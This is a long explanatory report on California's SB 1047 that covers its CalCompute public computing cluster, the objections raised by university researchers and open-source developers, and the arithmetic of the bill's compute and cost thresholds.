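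Foster compares the network with the US Postal Service and public investment in broadband. She also cites Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, as an expert on public options for AI. Sitaraman and Anne Alstott of Yale set out the general idea in a 2019 book, *The Public Option*, with examples such as public libraries and universities. A library gives people who cannot or will not buy a book another way to read it, without setting booksellers' prices or stopping anyone from opening a bookshop. A state university competes with private ones for students and professors, and offers a degree to many people who could not afford a private one.

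Public power is a less exact comparison. Publicly owned utilities supply electricity in Los Angeles and Sacramento, while private companies serve most of California's other large cities, and customers can compare their prices and service. But a household usually has only one electricity supplier, so a public utility replaces the private one in the area it serves. CalCompute's supporters wanted it to operate alongside private providers.

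#### Why own the machines?

A state could help researchers and startups without owning any machines by giving them vouchers to spend with private cloud companies. They could then start within weeks and choose the chips that suited their work.

Foster does not discuss vouchers, but her argument implies an objection to them. Most of the money would go to the three companies whose dominance she wants to reduce, and they would keep setting prices and terms. When the program ended, the state would have nothing left. A public owner could decide who goes first, and could choose people who would never become paying customers. Sitaraman and Alex Pascal made a similar argument in a 2024 paper on national security, which called for AI that the federal government would own and operate, partly so that it would not depend on a few contractors.

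How much a public cluster could change the market depends on its size. The Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025) claims that CalCompute will "dilute this concentrated market". Foster's closest model is Empire AI, a $400 million initiative in which New York universities share computing infrastructure. At the $1.80 an hour that Heim and Koessler assumed for an H100, $400 million would rent about 25,000 chips for a year. That would transform the work of a university department with 68 chips, but Meta alone planned to acquire 350,000. A cluster of Empire AI's size could give many people access to computing power without visibly affecting Amazon's prices.

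### Objections to a public cluster

The Assembly committee's June analysis quotes letters from opponents, and the quoted passages criticize the bill's safety duties but not CalCompute. The objections below apply to any public cluster, and the bill addressed some better than others.

#### Cost

Nobody had published an estimate of what CalCompute would cost. The closest official figures come from the following year, when the California Legislature analyzed the cost of a similar plan in SB 53. GovOps could not break down its costs for the planning work, and expected to rely on contract workers because the deadline was short. According to the analysis, if the University of California ran the cluster, there would be "unknown but potentially significant" cost pressures, which donations might partly offset.

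Foster replies that the postal service and broadband also cost public money, and that they widened access and brought economic growth in return. This is a reason to spend some public money, but it does not help a legislator decide how much.

Whether owning is cheaper than renting depends on how busy the machines are. Renting one H100 around the clock at $1.80 an hour costs about $16,000 a year, or $47,000 over three years. A state would save money by owning the chip if it could buy, house, power and staff it for less than that. But if the state needed the chip only half the time, renting would cost half as much. Most academic AI researchers have no budget for cloud computing, so a free cluster would probably have a queue rather than idle machines.

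#### Hardware that ages

The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so if a state spent its whole budget on chips in one year, the same money would buy four times as much computing power four years later. Renting with vouchers avoids this problem because rental prices fall as newer chips arrive.

Old chips are still useful for many purposes. For an academic with the typical four GPUs, a few dozen chips from an earlier generation would be a large improvement. Ageing hardware would most hurt people trying to train models near the frontier, which a state cluster was unlikely to support for long anyway. Buying new chips every year or two would reduce the problem, but it requires steady funding, which a single appropriation or a large one-time donation would not provide.

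#### A subsidy for chip makers

The sponsors argued against concentration among cloud companies, but the market for AI chips was even more concentrated, and Nvidia made most of them. A public cluster would take some business from Amazon or Microsoft and give a large order to Nvidia.

Vouchers would not avoid this, since cloud companies also buy chips from Nvidia and pass the cost on to their customers. By buying directly, the state would at least avoid paying the cloud company's profit. Neither approach would weaken Nvidia's position, and CalCompute's supporters did not claim otherwise.

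#### California's record with computer projects

California has had expensive failures with large computer systems. In 2013, for example, the state controller ended the contract for a new payroll system after the state had spent about $250 million on it. The February version of SB 1047 would have put the Department of Technology, which oversees such projects, in charge of CalCompute.

Moving the cluster to the University of California would have put it under a more experienced operator, though Calvin gave a different reason for the change. The university's San Diego campus has run a supercomputer center since the 1980s. But a university is better prepared to serve professors than startups or community groups, which have no campus account and may need much more help. Researchers at the most research-intensive universities already dominate the national shared systems. A cluster within the University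 of California could easily develop the same bias, and Calvin mentioned only open-source and academic research as benefiting from the move.

#### Safety research or wider access

The two aims would have competed for the same chips. Thoroughly testing a large model can occupy many chips for weeks, during which they could instead run hundreds of small projects for students and new companies. The February text named safety research first, but the final text left the choice to the consortium, whose instructions emphasized public benefit and access.

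Wiener offered a way to reconcile the bill's two aims. In his statement to the Assembly committee, he argued that if startups, researchers and community groups took part in developing large AI systems, those systems would better reflect "the values and needs of California communities". That may be true of whose interests AI serves, but giving more people access would not necessarily produce research on whether a model might help someone build a weapon, the concern of the bill's other half.

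### What CalCompute brought to the coalition

Two of the bill's three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, came to it through concern about AI itself. The third, Economic Security California Action, wanted to limit corporate power. It argued that the bill's two halves belonged together because the state had to "mitigate the harms of AI" and also make it serve the public interest. Olle's May statement likewise pairs tests for the largest models with access for people without "hundreds of millions to invest."

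The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adopted part of this argument, supporting "sensible guardrails" together with "leveling the playing field for academics and startups" in the letter that the Assembly committee quotes. The committee's excerpt from Encode Justice's letter covers only the risks of very large models. None of these statements describes CalCompute as a way to win votes or allies.

The committee's June list of registered supporters has 39 names, including the three sponsors. Many belong to the world of AI safety, such as Redwood Research, FAR AI, Apart Research and student groups at Harvard and MIT. There are also small technology companies and investment firms. Three organizations stand out because they campaign mainly on other matters:

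- SEIU California, the state council of the Service Employees International Union, a large labor union;
- the Latino Community Foundation, which funds and organizes Latino communities in California;
- Indivisible CA StateStrong, part of a national network of progressive activists.

CalCompute may be why the three groups supported the bill, but the committee did not quote a letter from any of them. A public service that limits the power of large technology companies would appeal to groups like these, and SEIU had an additional interest because its local unions represent many state employees. Each group could also have had other reasons, such as distrust of the industry or the bill's protections for employees who report dangers.

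The dates do not settle the question either. Indivisible and a council of iron workers' unions were already on the Senate Judiciary Committee's list in April. SEIU and the Latino Community Foundation appeared between April and June, but the CalCompute plan had been in the bill since February and had hardly changed. Five April supporters, including the iron workers and the Future of Life Institute, are missing from the June list. They had not necessarily changed their minds, because these lists record who sent a committee its position and can easily miss a group that did not write again.

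The evidence is clearest for Economic Security California Action, which led its first press release with the cluster, explained the price rule to the Senate, and kept campaigning for a public cluster after the veto. Without CalCompute, the bill would probably have had only two sponsors, both focused on AI risk, and would have been harder to present as a check on large companies.

CalCompute did not win over the bill's opponents. In April, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, praised its inclusion but still opposed the bill. The group objected that the safety duties would protect the largest developers from new competitors, and a cluster that might never be funded did not remove that concern. Foster later complained that the safety provisions had received most of the attention and that CalCompute had been "hidden in the bill".

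Wiener evidently thought the state could pursue the cluster without most of the safety duties. When the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) analyzed SB 53 the following April, the bill consisted of whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute.

Few of the people who stood to gain most from the cluster were listed as supporters of SB 1047. Some small AI companies registered in favor, but the only university on the June list was Chapman, a private institution in Southern California. The University of California, which would soon become the cluster's intended home, was not on it.

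## University researchers' objections and the arithmetic of the threshold

Academics were among CalCompute's main intended users, yet some of California's best-known AI professors asked the state to reject the bill that contained it. The most influential was Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Her ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, helped start the modern AI boom. She had spent years asking the government to pay for research computing and served on the federal task force that planned the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing for American researchers.

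### Li's essay

Li (2024), in *California’s well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem*, called SB 1047 well-meaning but predicted that it would hurt the public sector, universities and small companies, which were already at a disadvantage to the technology giants. Fortune published the essay on 6 August 2024, about three weeks before the final votes.

Two of her objections concerned developers in general. She wrote that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable along with the person who misused it, although no developer can predict every use. She also objected to requiring a "kill switch" for every model above the threshold, because programmers would hesitate to build on software that somebody else might delete.

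She argued that anything that discouraged companies from releasing model weights would damage teaching and research, because computer science students study open-weight models and their universities have too little data and compute to train their own. She also thought that academic models, which were below the threshold in 2024, might one day exceed it. If the country shifted AI investment toward the public sector, as she wanted, "academia would fall under SB-1047's regulation."

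Some of this was out of date. Since June, the bill had required a shutdown capability only for copies that the developer controlled, so nobody could have used the requirement to delete a model from a student's computer. Li's concern about liability was better founded, because a large developer did remain responsible for copies that others had lightly fine-tuned, but the "budding coders" she worried about were not training models that cost $100 million.

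Li called for "doubling down on public-sector AI investment" and recalled urging President Biden to adopt a "moonshot mentality". She did not mention CalCompute, perhaps because she thought an unfunded plan was not worth discussing or because she had not noticed it.

### Statements from the campuses

In the same week, AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, including Berkeley and Santa Cruz, signed a statement against the bill, as did postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at Stanford and the University of Southern California. CalChamber (2024), the news service of the California Chamber of Commerce, quoted their prediction of "broad negative consequences" for the sake of "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical public benefits". The signers expected companies to release fewer open models and considered the bill's exceptions for open weights inadequate. They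 also considered it unscientific to forecast AI risks and measure dangerous capabilities. This objection challenged the whole bill, since a developer cannot usefully assess the risk of a critical harm if nobody knows how to measure it.

The same article shows how confused the debate had become. It said the bill required a "positive safety determination" before training, a requirement the Assembly committee had removed in June. It also said the Frontier Model Division would be in the Department of Technology, although the committee had moved it to GovOps.

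In September, *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, an open letter to Newsom, collected 228 signatures, mostly from company founders, engineers and investors. Nine people signed as professors, six of them at Berkeley, Stanford, Santa Barbara or Santa Cruz. Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley wrote that the bill would kill open-source development, which he considered essential to AI research, "including work on AI safety." Surya Ganguli of Stanford asked the governor to regulate uses of AI instead and not to make people afraid to release open models.

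William Wang, who holds a chair in AI at Santa Barbara, feared that the bill would divert resources from core academic programs at the University of California. He did not say how, though he may have been thinking of CalCompute, which the bill would have placed there if possible.

These were the views of individuals. Neither the University of California nor Stanford seems to have taken an official position. UC Berkeley is a founding member of the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI development. The Alliance opposed the bill, but that does not mean the university did.

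NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) cites the professors' opposition as a reason for a veto. The trade groups that signed the letter also complained that amendments had reduced CalCompute to a feasibility study, giving the cluster more attention than Li had.

### The professors in favor

The day after Li's essay appeared, four senior professors sent state leaders a letter of "strong support". Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Stuart Russell of Berkeley co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Lawrence Lessig of Harvard is a law professor who founded Creative Commons, which publishes free licenses for sharing creative work. Bengio and Lessig had both long supported open source.

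In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) argued that the next generation of AI could help people attack critical infrastructure or develop weapons, and that some catastrophic risks might emerge "within years, rather than decades." They admitted that the nature and timing of these risks were uncertain, but saw that as a reason to start testing, whereas the campus statement treated it as a reason to wait.

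Most of the letter defends the bill as modest. The bill created no licensing system, and companies would assess their own risks without needing permission to train or release a model. It also did not impose strict liability, under which a company pays for a harm even if it was careful. The four professors wrote that AI systems capable of catastrophe faced fewer regulations than "sandwich shops or hairdressers". They strongly endorsed the protections for whistleblowers. They would have preferred federal rules, but thought Congress was deadlocked and that the Supreme Court had weakened federal agencies.

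Nine days after Li's essay, Bengio (2024) answered her in Fortune with *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. He expressed respect for her work and agreed that AI needed a moonshot, but one with rigorous safety protocols. He also pointed out that the shutdown rule did not apply to copies outside the developer's control. His argument that corporations must not "grade their own homework" fits awkwardly with the bill, which he had just praised for relying on developers' own assessments of risk. The final text did provide some outside checks, through annual audits and the attorney general.

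Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who often criticizes the AI industry, also replied to Li, in *Dear Fei-Fei*. He objected that she offered no alternative plan for preventing mass casualties or large cyberattacks, and noted that a company able to spend $100 million on one training run was hardly "little tech". The second point answers her argument about startups, but not her prediction that better-funded universities would eventually cross the threshold.

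More academics joined the supporters in early September. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that a group including Lessig called the bill a "solid step forward" but acknowledged that it did not address every risk. By the end of the month, the sponsors counted more than 70 academic researchers in their coalition.

Marcus, Bengio and the four letter-writers did not mention CalCompute either, so the leading academics on both sides argued only about the bill's safety duties. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, credits the idea for the computing cluster to Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit, and says that "some kind of deal" apparently combined the group's wish list with the safety advocates'.

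### Outside interests

Li had recently founded a company, World Labs. It had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024), and TIME reported that its investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had set up a website to organize opposition to the bill. The description of Li that Fortune ran with her essay did not mention the company. She had been campaigning for public research computing since before she founded World Labs.

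Other academic opponents had business ties. Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia, two of the Berkeley professors who signed the veto letter, had co-founded Databricks, a data company that released an open-weight model that spring. Yann LeCun signed as a professor at New York University but was also Meta's chief AI scientist.

Among the bill's supporters, Bengio had published an essay with a note that Wiener's office had facilitated it. Russell directed a Berkeley center that studies AI safety, Hinton had left Google the year before, and Marcus had a book about regulating Silicon Valley coming out. One signer of the veto letter accused supporters of setting up companies to profit from the bill, without naming any. Critics had already pointed to Gray Swan, a safety-testing startup co-founded by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. He announced that summer that he would give up his stake.

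### Could the bill have regulated a university?

One way to test Li's claim that the bill could apply to universities is to estimate the cost of training a large model. In 2024, a university would have needed about 39 million chip-hours on rented H100s to train a model with 10^26 operations, at a cost of about $70 million. These figures use Heim and Koessler's rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour and the speed behind their estimate, about 710 trillion operations a second per chip.

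The model would have met the compute threshold but not the $100 million one, so it would not have been covered. At more than about $2.56 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations would have cost more than $100 million, and the compute threshold alone would have decided coverage. If each chip ran at only half the assumed speed, the same run would take 78 million chip-hours and cost $140 million. The bill priced "that quantity of computing power" but did not specify whether wasted chip time counted. The trade groups in the NetChoice letter complained that the average market price would be "difficult to impossible" to determine, and their complaint was reasonable for a run close to the $100 million threshold.

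No university was close to the threshold of 10^26 operations. Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68 GPUs, which would have needed about 65 years to perform that many operations even if all of them were H100s. A $1 million research grant spent entirely on renting chips at $1.80 an hour would have paid for about 1.4% of the required operations.

The fine-tuning threshold was unlikely to affect university researchers, even though they fine-tune large models much more often than they train them. A group that used 128 H100s continuously for a month would perform about 2.4 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the 3 × 10^25 at which it would have become responsible for the new model. The $10 million floor that Wiener added in August gave academics further protection.

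#### What happens as compute gets cheaper

Li was more worried about the future, when universities might have more money. The $100 million condition exempts larger training runs over time, because a fixed sum buys more computing every year. The table starts from the $70 million estimate and assumes, as Heim and Koessler do, that a dollar buys twice as many operations every two years.

| Year | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
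|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | $18 million | 5.7 × 10^26 |
| 2030 | $9 million | 1.1 × 10^27 |

By 2030, a university could have trained a model with ten times the threshold compute without becoming subject to the bill, as long as it spent less than $100 million on the run. Annual inflation adjustments would have raised that spending limit slightly. The regulator could have lowered the compute threshold, but the bill still would not have covered a university that spent less than the limit.

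Li's worry would have been much more reasonable in the spring, before the bill had a dollar threshold. In 2030, a large research consortium could plausibly pay $9 million to train a model above 10^26 operations, and the clause about similar performance could have covered even cheaper models. In May the bill's backers acknowledged good-faith concerns about the burden on academic researchers, and the $100 million condition followed about two weeks later. Mowshowitz complained that the bill would weaken over time, but that weakening would have kept universities out of its reach.

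A public university that spent more than $100 million on a training run might still not have been subject to the bill's duties. The bill defined a developer as a "person", and the June text printed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defined a person as an individual, a company or one of several other kinds of body, including "any other nongovernmental organization". That wording suggests that public bodies were excluded. But the list also includes corporations, and the University of California is legally a corporation, so a court might have decided either way. Stanford could not have made this argument because it is a private university.

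#### The largest models since 2024

In June 2024 Lennart Heim, then at the RAND Corporation, told TIME that the bill would cover no existing system. That had changed by February 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates took several times 10^26 operations to train. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the models above 10^26 operations in 2026, partly because the leading companies rarely disclose their training compute.

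No university appears to be among them. As of 2026, even New York's new shared academic supercomputer would need about four years to reach 10^26 operations.

### Public clusters and the thresholds

Li might still have been right if a public cluster had given academics much more computing power than they could afford themselves. The federal NAIRR pilot and New York's Empire AI show what such clusters can do.

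The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the White House science office launched the NAIRR pilot in January 2024. Analysts at CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, calculated that the six computing resources the pilot initially offered had a combined speed of 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second, roughly that of 5,000 H100s. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take 307 days.

The pilot could not have come near the threshold in 307 days, because that figure assumes that every machine runs at its theoretical peak for a single project. The pilot divided its time among many projects, and much of the hardware was already busy with other science. CSET counted about 3.2 × 10^24 operations allocated to AI projects in total, or 3% of the threshold. One supercomputer, Summit, provided 87.5% of the pilot's capacity and was due to shut down in October 2024. Without it, the remaining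 machines would have needed almost seven years to reach the threshold, even at peak speed.

According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, NAIRR has since grown to include 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors, and it serves students, startups and small businesses as well as academics.

Empire AI began much smaller. Its first system, Alpha, had 104 H100s in 13 machines when it started work in October 2024, according to Columbia University, an Empire AI member. Its second, Beta, went into service at the University at Buffalo in August 2026. UBNow (2026), the university's news site, reports that Beta cost $40 million and has 11 times Alpha's training capacity, which would make it equivalent to about 1,150 H100s. The program as a whole has grown to $500 million. In *Who We Are*, Empire AI promises a permanent facility, Gamma, by the end of 2027, but Columbia expects the full Gamma system to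 start work in the first half of 2028.

The next table compares these clusters with SB 1047's two compute thresholds, 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations a second for a cluster whose operator had to check its customers. It uses the same 39 million chip-hours as before, so NAIRR takes slightly longer than 307 days. The last two rows are hypothetical, and the first shows what Empire AI's earlier budget of $400 million would have paid to rent for a year.

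| System | Equivalent H100s | Time to perform 10^26 operations | Share of the cluster threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical academic researcher | 4 | 1,100 years | Almost zero |
| Empire AI Alpha | 104 | 43 years | 0.1% |
| Empire AI Beta | 1,150 | 4 years | 0.9% |
| NAIRR pilot | 5,000 | 325 days | 4% |
| $400 million of rented chips | 25,000 | 65 days | 19% |
| Cluster at the threshold | 133,000 | 12 days | 100% |

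#### Could CalCompute have trained a covered model?

Whether a CalCompute user could have trained a covered model depends on how much money the legislature would have provided. At 2024 prices, training one would have taken more than $100 million worth of computing, or about 56 million chip-hours. A cluster of 25,000 H100s could have supplied that in about three months, but only if no one else used it. A cluster as large as the NAIRR pilot would have taken 15 months.

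A public cluster with a long queue would have been unlikely to give one group the whole machine for months. Empire AI says more than 300 projects are waiting to use Beta. If they shared it equally, each would have the equivalent of about four H100s, as many chips as the typical academic already has.

The customer checks were even less likely to apply. Renting 133,000 H100s for a year at $1.80 an hour would have cost about $2.1 billion. Unlike the model threshold, the cluster threshold had no dollar condition, so it would have become easier to cross as chips improved. The regulator could update other thresholds but not this one. On the same trend, the annual cost would have fallen to about $260 million by 2030, and a very well-funded CalCompute might have reached the threshold in the 2030s. It would then have had to identify any customer using enough compute to train a covered model, which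 a university cluster that reviews applications would do anyway.

### Research on other people's models

The safety duties would therefore almost certainly not have applied to CalCompute or its academic users. The duties could still have harmed academics if companies had responded by releasing fewer open-weight models.

The opponents mostly asserted that researchers depend on open models. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, sent Wiener a letter on 8 August with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, two organizations that build or host such models. Mozilla's copy of the letter describes academics' reliance on open models but gives no figures. A coalition argued in a letter published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, that open models have been essential to safety research and to interpretability, the study of how a model works inside. That claim is plausible, because interpretability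 researchers need to see a model's weights, and the leading companies do not give outsiders access to the weights of their closed models.

The chatbot Vicuna is an example of this dependence. Researchers at Berkeley and partner universities, including Gonzalez and Stoica, made it in 2023 by fine-tuning a model that Meta had made available to researchers. The training cost about $300, far less than they would have needed to build the underlying model.

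The same is true of much larger machines. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model at the time, two weeks before Li's essay. Meta reported that training it took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which Empire AI Alpha would have needed 16 years to perform. Because the weights are open, Alpha could fine-tune the model in about two months if fine-tuning takes 1% as much compute as training, which Heim and Koessler found to be typical.

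Large open models matter more to researchers who have a cluster than to those who do not. In the 16-bit format in which Meta published it, Llama 3.1 405B has about 810 gigabytes of weights, and an H100 of the type in Alpha has 80 gigabytes of memory. The model therefore needs more than ten chips, and a researcher with four cannot run it without compressing it heavily. The supply of large open models would have mattered most to the people CalCompute was supposed to help.

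Supporters of the bill acknowledged that it might make the most advanced open releases harder. Bengio wrote that compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models "much more advanced than those that exist today". He thought this was right because a developer cannot take back published weights. As an example, he cited an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography, against its developer's terms.

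The signers of the R Street Institute letter accepted that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but predicted that open models near the frontier would gradually be phased out. Researchers would have kept Llama 3.1 and everything released before it, and at worst would have lost later models above both thresholds. That loss would have been small at first and grown as the older models fell further behind. At about that time, CalCompute might have been ready to use, if the legislature had funded it.

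## Open-source developers' objections

University researchers feared that companies would stop releasing large open-weight models. Developers who released such models argued that if the bill kept them responsible for shutting down a published model, for later changes to it or for its misuse, their only safe choice would be to keep the weights private.

Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, made this case in his newsletter. Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI lab Answer.AI and helped develop the method of training a general language model and then fine-tuning it, made it in three posts between April and June 2024. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI made it in their joint letter to Wiener in August. Yann LeCun of Meta also campaigned against the bill. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024), Ng thanked LeCun and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, for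 helping defeat it.

### Regulating tools or uses

Ng's *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024) compares an AI model to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argues that if motor makers were liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. He wanted the law to regulate applications, such as AI in healthcare, rather than the underlying technology. The joint letter from Mozilla compares a model to a word processor, whose developer cannot promise that nobody will write a ransom note with it.

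These comparisons omit how extreme a harm had to be for the bill to count it. Ransom notes and most bombs would not have qualified. Wiener's *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) distinguishes between asking a model how to make a bomb, which a search engine can also explain, and using it to design a new biological weapon. Wiener wanted developers to test whether a model adds that much to what a criminal could already do.

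*What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) argues that the law should apply only to deploying a model, which means running it as part of a product such as ChatGPT, and not to releasing it, which means giving its weights and code to other people. Weights are a list of numbers and do nothing until someone connects them to inputs and lets the outputs affect the world, so in Howard's view harm comes only from deployment. He adds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rarely released their best models, so a law aimed at release would spare them. SB 1047 would have covered them, however, because a company selling access to a closed model had to pass the same assessment.

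Howard also thought that the bill's definition of an AI model defeated its purpose. The definition covered machines that infer how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". He argued that a newly trained model that only predicts the next word does not do this, so the bill would apply to almost nothing. If a court read the definition more broadly, he thought, the bill would block every large open model. In a follow-up, *The definition of ‘Artificial Intelligence’ in SB 1047* (2024), he reported that the wording came from a definition meant for AI systems. He was probably right, because the wording closely matches the international definition of an "AI system" that the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes in its April analysis.

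The final text kept the wording. A court would probably have ruled that generated text can influence a virtual environment, so the loophole was small. Howard proposed replacing "model" with "system" throughout the bill and regulating only deployment. The legislature did not adopt his proposal, and the bill continued to regulate release.

### Full shutdown

In the spring of 2024, open-source developers had good reason to fear SB 1047's shutdown requirement, which the Senate Judiciary Committee itself called a "kill switch". Until June, the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping a model, with all its copies and derivatives, on every computer in the possession of "a person". Read literally, that included a stranger's laptop. In an open letter of 20 May, Wiener assured developers that the requirement ended once they had released a model. This was evidently his intention, but the bill did not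 yet say so.

On 5 June he limited the definition to computers held by the original developer or by the operator of a large computing cluster. He also excluded models obtained under a standard license offered to everyone without negotiation, the kind used to release most open models. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exclusion was hard to interpret and did not go far enough.

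The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote the definition two weeks later. The new version covered only derivatives the developer controlled, and a developer could build the shutdown capability into its own hardware instead of the model. The committee told the open-source community to "rest easy" about kill switches in downloaded models. But the limit to what the developer controlled applied only to derivatives, not to the covered model itself. The final text applied it to both.

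The objection persisted after the clause that caused it was removed. Representative Zoe Lofgren still objected to a kill switch in a letter of 7 August, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) called her description inaccurate. In September the Carnegie Endowment (2024) still reported Li's objection to the kill switch.

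Only cloud companies would have needed the power to stop other people's copies, and only for customers renting enough computing power to train a covered model. Howard objected instead that training merely adjusts numbers and needs no shutdown capability. He accepted that a model connected to outside systems during training could do harm, but he would have regulated that as a form of deployment. The final text still required a shutdown capability before training.

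### Copies outside the developer's control

The dispute over derivatives was more serious. The spring version required the original developer to prevent people from using its model or a derivative to cause a critical harm, and to place "reasonable requirements" on anyone who made a derivative. A model counted as hazardous even if the danger appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned it to bring the danger out. The developer of an open model, unlike a company with a closed one, cannot stop anyone from fine-tuning it in that way.

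In June the Assembly committee removed the duty to place requirements on other developers and limited several other duties to copies that the original developer controlled. Ng's second letter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024), leaves out this limit. He quotes the duty to protect a covered model "and all covered model derivatives" from misuse, but marks an omission where the bill reads "controlled by the developer".

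The limit did not apply to every duty, however, as the final text shows.

| Duty | Did it extend to copies that other people had downloaded? |
|---|---|
| Security against theft, misuse and unsafe modification | No |
| Full shutdown | No |
| Reporting safety incidents | No |
| Testing for the risk of critical harm | Yes |
| Safeguards against critical harm | Yes |
| Making harms traceable to the model | Yes |
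| Not releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes |

Before publishing an open model's weights, its developer would have had to consider what others might do with them, and to keep them private if the risk was unreasonable. The developer would not have had to monitor the model's users, so the remaining open-source objection was to the duties before release.

A drafting error in the August amendments makes the original developer's responsibility for fine-tuned copies less certain. Read literally, the amendments removed most of these copies from the definition of a derivative. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* follows what the drafters evidently intended and treats the original developer as responsible for them. The literal reading would not have helped developers much, because their tests still had to account for later fine-tuning.

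### The fine-tuning line

Howard applied the early June fine-tuning threshold, 25% of the original training compute, to a real case. Qwen 2 72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered questions about Taiwan and Xinjiang in line with Chinese government policy. Other developers fine-tuned it into a model called Dolphin, which described Taiwan's status as disputed and reported the mass detention of Uyghurs. The fine-tuning took about 0.03% as long as the original training.

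For a model trained with 10^26 operations, 0.03% is 3 × 10^22 operations, which would cost about $21,000 at Heim and Koessler's price. The final threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations was a thousand times higher, so someone could transform a model's behavior while the original developer remained responsible for the result.

Lowering the threshold would have created a different problem, because a student who spent $21,000 on fine-tuning could have become a "developer" with all the bill's duties. Open-source developers who adapted other people's models wanted a high threshold, while those who released large models had reason to want a low one. Wiener's $10 million floor protected the people who adapted models but did not help a company deciding whether to release one.

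Ng had also feared that an unelected body could change the fine-tuning threshold at will and force small teams to hire auditors. The June text already required the regulator to base any change on the scientific literature and accepted standards. The $10 million floor added in August removed most of the remaining danger, since no small team spends that much on one fine-tuning run.

### Liability for other people's misuse

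Howard's April submission to the bill's drafters, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), argued that if developers were liable for misuse of their general-purpose tools, only large companies with well-funded legal teams could afford to make them. Wiener replied in May that he had rejected automatic liability and had not allowed members of the public to sue under the bill. He also argued that Californians could already sue the largest developers under ordinary injury law, and that the bill clarified what those developers had to do to be careful.

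The June text still covered harms that a model "enabled", which could include harms it had contributed to only slightly. In August Wiener changed the word to "materially enabled" and excluded harms that the developer's own actions had not caused or materially enabled. Calvin explained that if a criminal modified a safe model to make it dangerous, but could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer would not be liable.

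The same amendments addressed two of the main complaints in a letter Mozilla had sent a week earlier: that "reasonable assurance" was too open-ended and that developers had to name their tests in advance. Mozilla had also asked for a broader definition of open-source AI that would include models released with some restrictions on their use. The final definitions left out the term, but none of the safety duties had depended on it.

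Ng's worry about juries still applied. A developer might take safeguards that seemed adequate at the time, and a jury might find them unreasonable years later, when opinions about AI had changed. Makers of cars and medicines face the same uncertainty, but they have decades of court decisions to guide them. Nobody had yet established what reasonable care meant for publishing a model's weights.

After the legislature passed the bill, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) thanked Wiener for "many of the positive changes" but asked Newsom to consider the harm to open source. Its main example was that the bill did not require the state to update the compute threshold as AI proved safe. This was only partly true, because the bill required GovOps to issue new regulations on the threshold every year from 2027 but did not require it to raise the number. The AI Alliance told the governor that its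 concerns from May remained and did not mention any of the amendments.

In June the Assembly committee listed the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, and Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns against surveillance, as "support if amended". The committee did not record which amendments they wanted.

### Releasing weights cannot be undone

Supporters and opponents agreed that fine-tuning could remove an open model's safety training. Ng wrote that there was no known defense against this, and Howard wrote that a few hours on one modest computer could completely change a model's behavior. Ng and Howard concluded that the developer should not be responsible for what followed, while supporters such as Bengio concluded that the developer had to be careful before release, because nobody could recall the weights afterward.

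Howard's alternative was to regulate the people who deploy AI systems. This would work well for a bank or a hospital, which regulators can identify and which has a reason to obey the law. It would not work for someone who downloads a model to build a weapon, and Howard conceded that such rules "can't actually control what people do". The threat of punishment is a reasonable deterrent for most crimes, but the bill was concerned with harms so large that punishing someone afterward would be little help.

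The opponents answered that closed models are dangerous too. Howard argued that concentrating AI in a few companies creates single points of failure, and that outsiders can find and fix problems only if they can examine a model's weights. He noted that the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had stressed the need for this kind of access. Mozilla similarly argued that regulators and civil society groups can test an open model without its developer's permission. Lofgren cited a federal report from that July that advised against restricting open weights for the time being.

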